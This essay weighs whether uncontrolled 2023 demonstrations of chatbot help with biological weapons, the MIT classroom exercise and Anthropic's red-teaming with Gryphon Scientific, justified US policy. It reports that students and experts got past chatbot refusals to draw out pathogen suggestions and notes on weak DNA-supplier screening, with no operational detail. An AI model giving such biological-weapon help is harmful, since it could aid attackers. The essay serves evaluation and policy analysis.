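# Whether early uncontrolled demonstrations of AI biological risk should have driven policy in 2023

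## Uplift, control groups and the question about 2023

In 2023 AI executives and senior politicians in the United States and Britain warned that chatbots might soon help people make biological weapons. The public evidence was thin. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The AI company Anthropic published a short summary of tests it had run with biosecurity experts, and briefed officials in private. Neither account included a comparison with similar people using a search engine, so neither could show that a chatbot made an attack easier. On 30 October the White House issued an executive order on AI that contained several biosecurity provisions. The dispute is over whether the government should have acted on such evidence.

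The two camps agree about the evidence more than their tone suggests. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) called the advantage models gave over internet access "likely small today" but fast-growing, and listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to run. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the Oxford biosecurity researcher Sandbrink described the risks as largely speculative but still thought it prudent to prepare for them. On the sceptical side, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the available science did not support the popular concern. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what a government should do when the evidence is weak but the possible harm is large.

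### What a control group adds

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Measuring it requires testing people both with and without the system. Suppose ten people with a chatbot answer, on average, eight out of ten questions on a subject they have never studied. If ten similar people with a search engine also average eight, the uplift is zero. If they average three, the uplift is five questions. If they average nine, the uplift is negative, meaning the chatbot lowered its users' scores.

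The comparison works only if the two groups are alike. People who choose to use a chatbot may be more motivated or better with computers than people who don't, so researchers assign participants to the groups at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a matter of internal validity, meaning whether access to the AI, rather than another difference between the groups, caused the result. A study without internal validity can still describe what happened, but it cannot support a claim about what the AI caused.

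Only controlled studies make that comparison. The MIT exercise was an uncontrolled demonstration, and so was Anthropic's red-teaming, as published, in which experts tried to draw harmful output from a system to find its dangers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists but can't establish a systematic gain across a population of non-experts. In their own study, which they ran largely from Amazon, model output reached the level of expert instruction in all four fields they tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. If public sources already teach well enough, a chatbot can match expert instruction and still add little that a study can detect.

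Researchers who include a control group have to decide which tools its members may use. They usually allow the internet without AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. That baseline has become harder to maintain because search engines now build AI into their results and participants can consult a chatbot at home after the session ends. It would have been easier to maintain in mid-2023, which makes the lack of a control group in the early demonstrations a little more frustrating in hindsight.

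The word "uplift" has also come to mean different things. RAND researchers have used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that OpenAI has also applied it to the difference between one model version and the next. In that sense, a model can provide uplift over last year's version even if it helps people no more than a library would.

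Marginal risk, a broader idea, is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines and textbooks, already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use biosecurity to show how analysts can reach opposite conclusions when they don't assess marginal risk. One researcher observes that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and infers a risk, while another observes that the same information is on the internet and infers that there is none. Both observations can be true, but neither shows how much risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues say that an analysis that leaves out marginal risk is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient on its own to show whether risk has increased.

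A rough formula connects the two terms. Let *N* be the number of people who try to carry out an attack, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the average harm from a success. Expected harm is then

*N* × *p* × *H*.

Uplift studies mainly measure AI's effect on *p*, but marginal risk is the change in the whole product, and AI could alter the other terms too. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Batalis notes that the perception of lower barriers alone might attract people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach. That would raise *N* even if they learned nothing from the chatbot, and no experiment that recruits a fixed number of volunteers would detect it.

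### From wanting to cause harm to causing it

A person who intends an attack has to choose an agent, acquire it or the materials for it, produce it in a usable form and quantity, and release it so that it reaches people. More detailed accounts divide these steps further. Peppin and colleagues stress that information helps mostly at the early stages, and that nobody is harmed until someone completes the later ones.

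This is a serious objection to the 2023 demonstrations, though people sometimes overstate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 90% chance of choosing a suitable agent, then a 30% chance of acquiring what is needed, a 5% chance of producing the agent and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. The overall chance is 0.27%. A chatbot that guaranteed a good choice would raise that only to 0.30%, because that stage had little room for improvement. A chatbot that doubled the chance of successful production would double the total, to 0.54%. The added risk therefore depends largely on whether AI helps at the stages where people usually fail. The MIT exercise covered choosing an agent and planning how to acquire it, all on paper, and nobody attempted any laboratory work.

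Many biosecurity specialists think that people who try to make biological weapons fail at the laboratory work because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing such work and is hard to convey in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, made this argument in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). She said that living material is fragile, that each step needs its own trained specialists, and that a model cannot replicate their hands-on wisdom.

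Sandbrink distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge, which weakens the objection somewhat. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, and a chatbot may not help much with it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that a scientist could put into words but that rarely appear in published protocols. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several specialists' expertise. A good AI assistant might supply some of the weak and communal kinds. His historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose lead biologist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant written protocols but still failed at a key laboratory step. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice and troubleshooting might have helped him complete it. That is conjecture, and Sandbrink grants that the cult had other reasons for failing.

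Later testing has further blurred the line between written and tacit knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, describes a test of troubleshooting in hands-on virology, designed by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suspects that people call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. But answering a question about a failed experiment is different from fixing the experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" only for gains in physical work, as distinct from gains in knowledge, and a test of one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

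### Chatbots and biological design tools

"AI" in this debate covers both chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or propose molecules. The best-known related program is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

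Sandbrink writes that chatbots could lower the barriers to misuse, while design tools could raise the ceiling of harm. In the formula above, chatbots would mainly affect *p* for people with little training, and design tools would mainly affect *H* for people with a lot of it. Batalis draws a similar distinction between types of user. In autumn 2023, a novice might find a chatbot useful for gathering information but was unlikely to operate a design tool successfully. An experienced scientist had little need for a chatbot's explanations but could get real help from a design tool. The two kinds of tool may merge as chatbots learn to run specialised software for users.

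The 2023 demonstrations tested chatbots, so they provide no evidence about whether biological design tools are dangerous. A policy aimed at those tools, which learn from biological sequences, needs a separate justification.

### Four questions about 2023

Arguments about that year tend to run together four questions that can have different answers.

The demonstrations showed that chatbots could produce relevant and sometimes expert-level information on a dangerous subject. This is some evidence of uplift, since a chatbot that produced only nonsense could hardly give any, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots give real uplift. She is certain that a demonstration will look alarming if they do, and thinks it 80% likely to look alarming if they merely repeat what is online. An alarming demonstration should raise her estimate only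 to about 24%. A controlled study could change it much more, because the study's result would depend on whether the uplift was there.

The demonstrations came before the policy, but that alone does not show that they caused it. One of the order's main biosecurity measures was synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check who their customers are and what they are buying. According to CSET, experts had recommended it for nearly two decades, and the US health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Concern about AI may have opened a policy window, a short period when political attention makes a previously impossible measure possible. If so, the demonstrations could have affected the timing of an old proposal without supplying the reasons for it.

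Whether acting was right, given what people knew then, depends on the probability and size of the harm, the cost of the measure and what would be lost by waiting to learn more, not on how events turned out. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and has a one in a hundred chance of averting a loss of 1,000. The expected saving is 10, so adopting it is sensible, even though 99 times out of 100 nothing happens and the money looks wasted. Conversely, an official who acts on a baseless rumour has decided badly even if the rumour later proves true. The answer can also differ between measures. Synthesis screening guards against attackers who never use a chatbot, so there is a case for it even if chatbots provide no uplift. The case for restricting chatbots because of what they might teach depends on there being some uplift.

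Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, found no significant help from the models available at the time, as Transformer reported. Anthropic had found some uplift for novices in a small controlled study of planning in 2025, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. We can infer little from the absence of an attack. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops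 people. The order also explains little of that absence, since the Trump administration revoked it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

What people knew in 2023 is the question most easily distorted by hindsight, so the order of events matters. The dates below draw on Anthropic, Semafor and *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

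- **6 June 2023:** Soice and colleagues post their paper on the MIT classroom exercise.
- **21 July:** AI companies make commitments at the White House that include security testing for biological risks.
- **26 July:** Anthropic publishes its red-teaming summary, shortly after Amodei's Senate testimony.
- **25 September:** *The Telegraph* reports Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's fear that little time remains to act.
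- **30 October:** The White House issues the executive order.
- **1 November:** Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London, warns of "AI-formulated bio-weapons".
- **15 November:** Semafor reports that RAND has yet to release the final results of its study of whether AI gives attackers an advantage.

RAND published that study on 25 January 2024, and OpenAI published its own controlled study on 31 January, about three months after the order.

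## The MIT classroom exercise of June 2023

In an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", Soice and colleagues, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, asked students who were not scientists to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Anyone with graduate training in the sciences abstained. The students worked in three groups of three or four and had one hour. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, their chatbots included ChatGPT (with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and FreedomGPT. Students could also use search engines on their own devices. Each group reported its findings at the end, and Soice and colleagues worked from those reports instead of detailed records of the conversations.

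Within the hour the chatbots had proposed four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might make them, pointed to published laboratory instructions and given troubleshooting advice. They also described weaknesses in DNA suppliers' checks and suggested where people without laboratory skills could find help. All three groups got past the safeguards, one without much trickery.

### What the exercise could establish

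The result about safeguards is solid, because a single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and three groups of non-scientists succeeded in an hour. AI companies at the time relied heavily on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Soice and colleagues concluded that this did not reliably keep dangerous expertise from people who wanted it, and the exercise supports that conclusion, at least for the models of spring 2023. It also shows that chatbots could gather relevant public information about several stages of the task and explain it in language a non-scientist could follow.

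The exercise did not test whether the students would have done as well with only a search engine. No group worked without a chatbot, and everyone could also search the web, so the groups' findings came from a mixture of the two. A student might have found a name through a search and asked a chatbot to explain it, or the other way round. Without records, nobody can now separate the two contributions.

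The missing records also mean that nobody can count the wrong answers. Science|Business, a research-policy news service, reported in 2023 that the chatbots had left out certain key steps, and that some of the pathogens they suggested might not cause mass disease today because many people are already immune. Errors matter more in longer tasks. Suppose a plan depends on ten pieces of advice, and a chatbot has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. All ten will be right only about 35% of the time, and a novice may be unable to tell which advice is wrong. Nobody in the exercise did any laboratory work that could have exposed mistakes.

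The students may not have been typical novices. They were taking a course with a biologist who specialises in pandemic threats, and they probably knew better than most people what to ask.

### A strong abstract and a modest method

In their abstract, Soice and colleagues wrote that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once someone has credibly identified them, even to people with little laboratory experience. In the methods section they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise", and they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert. It is hard to support the claim in the abstract with an exercise of this kind.

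The claim is a forecast, which makes it a little easier to defend, and it applies only once scientists have credibly identified an agent that could cause a pandemic. Someone who thought that models would keep improving, and that researchers would go on publishing such identifications, could reasonably have believed it in 2023. But the exercise gave it very little support. It tested only the chatbots available at the time, so it measured no trend, and it stopped at the point where a person would have to start making something. It would have been more accurate, though less widely repeated, to say that chatbots could already help non-scientists collect relevant information and that nobody yet knew whether this made an attack easier.

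### Would a control group have taken long?

The paper was published at once because the safeguards had failed and the models were already in public use. In a passage that The Decoder quoted, it described new and more reliable safeguards as "urgently needed". Open-weight models added to the urgency, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Meta released one, Llama 2, that July.

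A small search-only group would have required only about ten more non-scientists, another hour, and an expert to score both sets of reports without knowing which was which. Allowing for ethics approval and recruitment, this might have delayed the paper by a few weeks. If it had been posted on 6 July instead of 6 June, it would still have preceded Amodei's Senate testimony and come almost four months before the executive order. The admission in the paper about reliability also weakens the case for haste, since chatbots that could not yet guide a novice did not create an emergency in which a few weeks mattered.

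Comparing three groups with chatbots to three without would have had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, unless the effect was enormous. If chatbots made no difference, the three chatbot groups would still take the top three places by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to choose three groups from six. Any less complete lead for the chatbot groups would have been even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a gain too small to be conclusive, even with 100 participants.

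A conclusive experiment would have taken months, and the researchers can fairly say that they could not have run one by June. But a rough comparison with students who used only search engines would still have been useful. If those students had found the same four pathogens and the same published instructions, readers would have seen how little the chatbots had added. If they had found almost nothing, the warning would have been much stronger. A more careful abstract would not have delayed publication.

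### Which recommendations needed uplift?

Soice and colleagues made three recommendations, and the lack of a control group damages them to very different degrees.

The paper on the exercise recommended that outside experts evaluate models before release. The case for this doesn't depend on anyone having shown uplift, because evaluation is how one would find out. The burden depends on the details. According to The Decoder, the proposal covered every new model at least as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, so it would have included many models that nobody considered dangerous. A rule that blocked release after a bad result would need more justification than one that only required a test. Under a blocking rule, evaluators would also need to compare models with search, or they would repeat the exercise's main weakness at greater expense.

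They also wanted developers to remove a small set of scientific papers from training data. Science|Business quoted their view that this would "suffice to eliminate nearly all of the risk". Of the three measures, this one depends most on uplift, because removing the papers changes little if a would-be attacker can find and understand them through a search engine. The recommendation also requires evidence that removal works. Two years later, in slides for the California Assembly titled *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt (2025) put the full set of papers at 1% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and described the method's efficacy as "untested". He added that users could supply the missing papers themselves by training an open-weight model further or pasting them into a conversation. Removal may still be a sensible precaution if it hinders ordinary researchers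 little, but no experiment supported the claim that it would eliminate "nearly all of the risk".

Their last recommendation was universal synthesis screening, extended to the contract laboratories and remotely operated laboratories that do experimental work for customers. Esvelt's slides describe a test in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped material to a customer with a false affiliation and no reason to order it. The combined shipments would have been enough to make a controlled virus. This is better evidence for screening than the classroom exercise, and it does not depend on chatbots. The exercise added a reason to act quickly, because if people can learn from chatbots where screening is weak, a gap that only specialists knew about becomes easier to find.

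Esvelt was also already an advocate of screening. He co-founded SecureBio, the nonprofit that later designed the virology troubleshooting test, and SecureDNA, which offers DNA makers free screening software. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, introduced him as an advocate of screening all synthetic DNA. The exercise thus ended in a recommendation that its best-known author already favoured, and readers in 2023 had good reason to want people without that commitment to repeat it. Researchers who expect to find a danger may stop looking once they have found it, and so may overlook the lack of a control group. The ties do not show that the students' reports were false or that Esvelt and his co-authors were after money. Few people can judge this kind of material without having worked in biosecurity, so excluding everyone with such ties would exclude most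 of the competent judges.

### How the finding travelled

Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) appeared ten days after the paper. It described the participants as undergraduates, as did MIT News, the university's own press office, although Soice and colleagues had not. This small slip makes the students sound less capable and the chatbots more capable. Axios also warned that designing a virus on a screen differs from making one in a laboratory and releasing it.

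Other headlines went further. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) called the four pathogens new, though scientists already knew all of them, and acknowledged only further down that chatbots could not yet take someone without expertise all the way to a weapon. The Decoder said in its headline that chatbots let people with no training "create pandemic viruses", and its article attributed the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", presumably because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In Argentina, El Cronista's *La escalofriante revelación de la inteligencia artificial* told readers that the experiment had shown that anyone without scientific knowledge could create a dangerous virus, although the students had created nothing. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) later observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists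 that many headlines about AI and bioweapons give the impression that anyone with bad intentions can now get a sophisticated weapon.

The paper reached Congress within 16 days. On 22 June Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asking it to assess the harms of generative AI. They wrote that AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons" (Markey 2023) and cited the paper in a footnote, alongside a preprint on chatbots in chemistry and a news report about chemical weapons. The wording was cautious, and biological weapons got half a sentence in the letter, which also covered scams, defamation and energy use.

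On July 18, Markey and Senator Ted Budd introduced two bills, and a press release from Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, cited the exercise as one of two studies behind them. It credited the students with finding that chatbots can help people without laboratory training "develop" viruses, which overstated an exercise done entirely on paper. The bills were more restrained. One called for a risk assessment by the health department, according to *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), from Markey's office, and the other called for a preparedness strategy. Asking officials to study a danger is a reasonable response even to weak evidence of it.

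The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in a written statement to the Senate that the exercise had shown how easy it was to get detailed advice on creating "new pathogens" despite the chatbots' guardrails. He was right about the guardrails, but by calling the pathogens "new" he repeated the mistake in Business Insider's headline.

A later research agenda, *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, made a subtler change when it cited the paper among "empirical evaluations" that had found that AI assistance can improve people's attempts to plan an attack. The exercise had nothing to compare its results with, so it could not show an improvement. Such a citation is more likely to mislead than a lurid headline, because policy analysts trust citations and rarely have time to check the methods behind them. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science*, accused one policy paper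 on open-weight models of building an "illusion of evidence" from citations of this kind.

### What Esvelt has argued since

In 2023 Esvelt was focusing increasingly on open-weight models. He told Science|Business that people would remove any safeguards "within days" of a large model's release, and that companies such as Meta should carry some liability for what others did with their models. That November, a follow-up exercise from the same circle used an open-weight model and again had no comparison group with only internet access.

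Esvelt was more cautious in his May 2025 slides than in the 2023 abstract. He wrote that current models could give only limited aid to most malicious actors, because the models made mistakes and few users were competent enough to correct them. He answered the objection that studies had found little uplift by saying this was "(arguably) true" in early 2024. The students' chatbots had included GPT-4, the model in OpenAI's January 2024 study, so his answer suggests that the uplift in June 2023 was arguably small too. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years, between May 2026 and May 2028, if progress continued at the same rate.

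As evidence that the situation had changed since early 2024, he cited better models with web access, OpenAI's decision to raise its own rating of biological risk, and tests in which models outscored expert virologists. He also described two findings that bear more directly on the comparison with search. With skilled prompting, models had identified a threat that he considered extremely hard to find through Google. Another model had designed a hypothetical toxin using a biological fact that he did not know. If he is right, "it's all on the internet" is no longer a good reply, at least for some information. But he withheld the details as an information hazard, so outsiders cannot check them. Both cases also appear to show what a model can do for an expert who knows how to question it, so they leave open how much a student could get from one in an hour.

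Esvelt has kept testing chatbots. In a 2026 New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reported that Esvelt had shared conversations in which leading chatbots discussed ways of causing biological harm, and that he had consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Esvelt now wants companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. That would affect many more legitimate researchers than removing 1% of a literature database, and its effectiveness depends even more on the information being hard to get elsewhere.

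Esvelt's most recent warnings are about biological design tools. In GBH's *Human viruses created by AI* (2026), he discussed researchers who had used AI to design 16 viruses that infect bacteria. He called that work extremely safe but feared that someone could train an open-weight model of the same type on human viruses. The United States had just banned federal funding for making human viruses that might escape existing immunity, but exempted computational work. Esvelt argued that the government should consider extending the ban to computational methods of designing pandemic viruses.

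## Anthropic's red-teaming with Gryphon Scientific and the warnings to Washington

Readers of the MIT paper could see how the exercise worked and criticize it. Anthropic was running a larger study in the same months, with experts instead of students, but it published only a short summary and told officials more in private.

Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that began working with AI developers in February 2023. Over about six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning one of Anthropic's models. They used a secure version without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users, and learned how to get past its refusals. The team first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how often and how accurately a model would have to supply it. This was a sensible way to start, because a single alarming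 answer is weak evidence of danger. The model rarely gave expert-level answers in most areas but often did in others, and larger models did better.

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), sent to a Senate forum on AI risk in December, gave a fuller account of the method. Gryphon used a rubric of several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge at every step toward a weapon. Staff asked each question at least ten times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus with pandemic potential, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with it at a postdoctoral level.

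"At least sometimes" is a low bar when there are ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has about an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten, even though most of its answers are wrong and only an expert may recognise the correct one. "Nearly always" is more worrying, and Casagrande did not say how many questions were in that group.

Senator Richard Blumenthal later contrasted Anthropic's use of leading experts with another company's use of graduate students. Experts are better at judging whether a model's answer is right, but tests with experts could not show how much a novice would gain from the model.

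### A trend in capability is not uplift

Gryphon's one comparison was with versions that simulated, with the developers' help, how models had performed several months or a year earlier. In tests using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times, the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought his team had tested the models at an unusual moment, because a year earlier he would probably have called the risk low, and a year later models might exist that could truly help an attacker.

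The comparison between the older and newer versions of the model was probably very precise. If Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times, its estimate of a model's accuracy would usually fall within one percentage point of the true rate, whereas with ten attempts it could be 30 points off. But a precise estimate of a model's accuracy doesn't show what people could do without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older version answers 20% of the questions correctly and the newer one 60%. The newer model may add very little if novices with a search engine can answer 70%, but a great deal if they can answer only 10%. The improvement between versions is the same in both cases, so repeating the questions more times would not show which case is real.

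An official could still infer from the trend that models should eventually become more useful than search engines, if models keep improving and search engines stay about as useful as they are. To estimate when, the official would need to know how well people do with search and assume that a few past versions predict the next ones. Casagrande wrote that the red-teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library.

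### A box of test tubes at the White House

Government officials saw one of Casagrande's demonstrations long before the public heard of it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carrying a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds to brief a room full of White House officials. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

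The description of Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023 and places it in a secure building next to the White House. The visit came about two months after Gryphon began working with AI developers, before the MIT paper, and six months before the executive order. The article about the visit did not appear until August 2024, so most outsiders could not evaluate the demonstration when it might have influenced policy.

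The box showed that a chatbot had produced a recipe that Casagrande, an expert, took seriously, and that he could gather the ingredients. If he got them from ordinary suppliers, it may also have shown a weakness in the suppliers' checks, but that weakness would exist without chatbots. The box was not evidence that a novice could have done the same, that the chatbot had been necessary, or that putting the ingredients together was the easy part, though officials could easily have drawn those conclusions. Casagrande had the training to tell a good recipe from a bad one and might well have managed without the chatbot. The phrase "if assembled correctly" also covers the laboratory work, where many specialists expect novices to fail.

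Bloomberg called the episode a "stunt" that alarmed officials. There is nothing wrong with using a prop to get busy people's attention, and a danger can be real even if its demonstration is theatrical. But the box would have looked the same whether the chatbot had contributed a lot or nothing. A second box, from a colleague who had used only a search engine, would have given the officials a comparison.

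### Amodei's argument to the Senate

On 25 July Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, a day before Anthropic posted its summary. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, made an argument that breaks down into five steps:

1. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks.
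2. Today's AI systems can fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. AI systems are improving quickly and predictably.
4. Within two to three years, there is therefore a substantial risk that they will fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.
5. Many more people could then have the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack.

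To support the third step, he measured an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 32-fold over two years at the low end and 8,000-fold over three years at the high end. This very wide range describes what goes into a model. A forecast about biological weapons also requires knowing how much better at biology each increase makes the model, and how much that helps an attacker.

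Most of the argument therefore depended on the unpublished data. The first two steps together imply that models supply knowledge people could not find by searching, which is a claim about marginal risk. Anthropic had not tested this with a control group. Its experts knew the literature, so their opinion is some evidence. But models learn largely from public text, so some of this knowledge was probably scattered across many sources, and a patient searcher might have found more of it than the experts expected.

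The data also had to show that models could help at the stages where attackers usually fail. The fourth step holds only if the remaining gaps are like the ones models had begun to fill. If those gaps were mostly in tacit knowledge, better answers from a model might never be enough. Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one, but details of the red-teaming could not have shown whether they were, because the experts had tested only what the model wrote.

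His wording became firmer during the afternoon. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left the condition about safeguards out of his forecast when he read his opening statement. Later he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than "a substantial risk". Near the end he urged the senators to think in terms of 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". These are small slips of the kind people make when they speak without notes, but they all made the danger sound closer or more certain.

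Amodei wanted the government to secure the supply of advanced chips and models, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research on how to test them. The request for research funding suited the evidence best. He told the senators that the science of testing was at an early stage and that regulation would be a "rubber stamp" unless someone could measure the risks.

### How senators, officials and the press stated the risk

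Casagrande's December statement, made five weeks after the executive order, contained an admission that would have been useful much earlier. He called it "a major shortcoming of our work so far" that nobody had made a large enough comparison to measure how much language models could help a malicious actor. He wrote that such experiments would show whether these tools lowered the barriers more than conventional information technology did. He had only a preliminary and mixed result from a small study with RAND.

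Politicians and reporters had been much less careful. In his opening remarks at the July hearing, Blumenthal said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added, "It may be shorter." Later he described a superhuman AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". Anthropic's biological study did not examine this danger, which is different from that of a chatbot advising a human attacker.

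Bartz's Reuters account of the hearing, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted Amodei's finding that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but cut the sentence off before "incompletely and unreliably". It did report Amodei's view that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) linked bioweapons to human extinction in its headline and called Amodei a senator. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* changed his estimate of two to three years to "as little as two years". The Washington Times (2023) began with a warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", but later quoted Amodei's qualification in full.

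Officials also tended not to compare chatbots with other sources of information. In an August interview with Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), the adviser said it was "clearly" concerning that people could coax a chatbot into telling them how to build a weapon. She did not discuss whether they could have learned it elsewhere. Harris went furthest. Anthropic had reported "the first, nascent signs of risk", but she warned, in a remark that CNAS quoted, that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

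### Checking a claim that nobody can see

Anthropic withheld its detailed findings because they were "highly sensitive". This was a good reason to withhold some of them, because a transcript in which a chatbot gives accurate advice on biological weapons is an information hazard whether or not the study's wider conclusions are right. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported that publishing red-teaming findings in general improves understanding of the models, but that some people worry it helps adversaries.

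Because of the secrecy, outsiders have to take the claim on trust. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Their reaction is evidence that the briefings were persuasive, but much weaker evidence that the results were right. A listener without a background in biology could not tell whether an answer was accurate, and even a biologist could not tell from a briefing how novices would have done with a search engine. Rival companies may not have known much more. When OpenAI described earlier research in January 2024, it relied on "statements from Anthropic" for Anthropic's findings.

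Anthropic could have published more without releasing anything dangerous. Readers would have learned a lot from the number of questions, the share the model answered correctly, how the experts scored the answers and how much the model improved between versions. Casagrande revealed the approximate number of questions and the outline of the version test in December, and it is hard to see how either could help an attacker. Anthropic had a reason to withhold a breakdown by topic, which could have shown attackers where a chatbot was most useful, but that reason does not apply to the overall score.

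One remedy is to have reviewers with security clearances or confidentiality agreements read the full transcripts and publish a verdict. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who testified beside Amodei, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some research on countermeasures to dangerous AI should be classified, shared only with trusted parties and done by non-profit organisations. Anthropic asked for impartial third-party evaluators in its July post, but neither the company nor Casagrande reported that an independent reviewer had examined the 2023 results and published a judgement. Gryphon was a separate organisation, but it was working for Anthropic. Briefing officials does not replace an independent review, because the company chooses what they see.

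This dispute would have suited an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together and say in advance which results would change their minds. Casagrande and a sceptic such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could have agreed on the questions and run a blind comparison between novices with a chatbot and novices with a search engine. They could have published the scores but not the questions. Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande mentioned such a plan.

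Researchers can also publish their methods and withhold the dangerous content. Casagrande partly did this in December, and others soon went further. RAND (2024) omitted details that could help an attacker from its published report. OpenAI published a sample model response with some of the text covered by grey bars. Both had run controlled studies, so withholding dangerous content did not prevent a comparison with the internet.

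According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, selected outside safety researchers had been able to use Claude since 2022. They could run their own tests, but they could not check Gryphon's results without its questions and scores.

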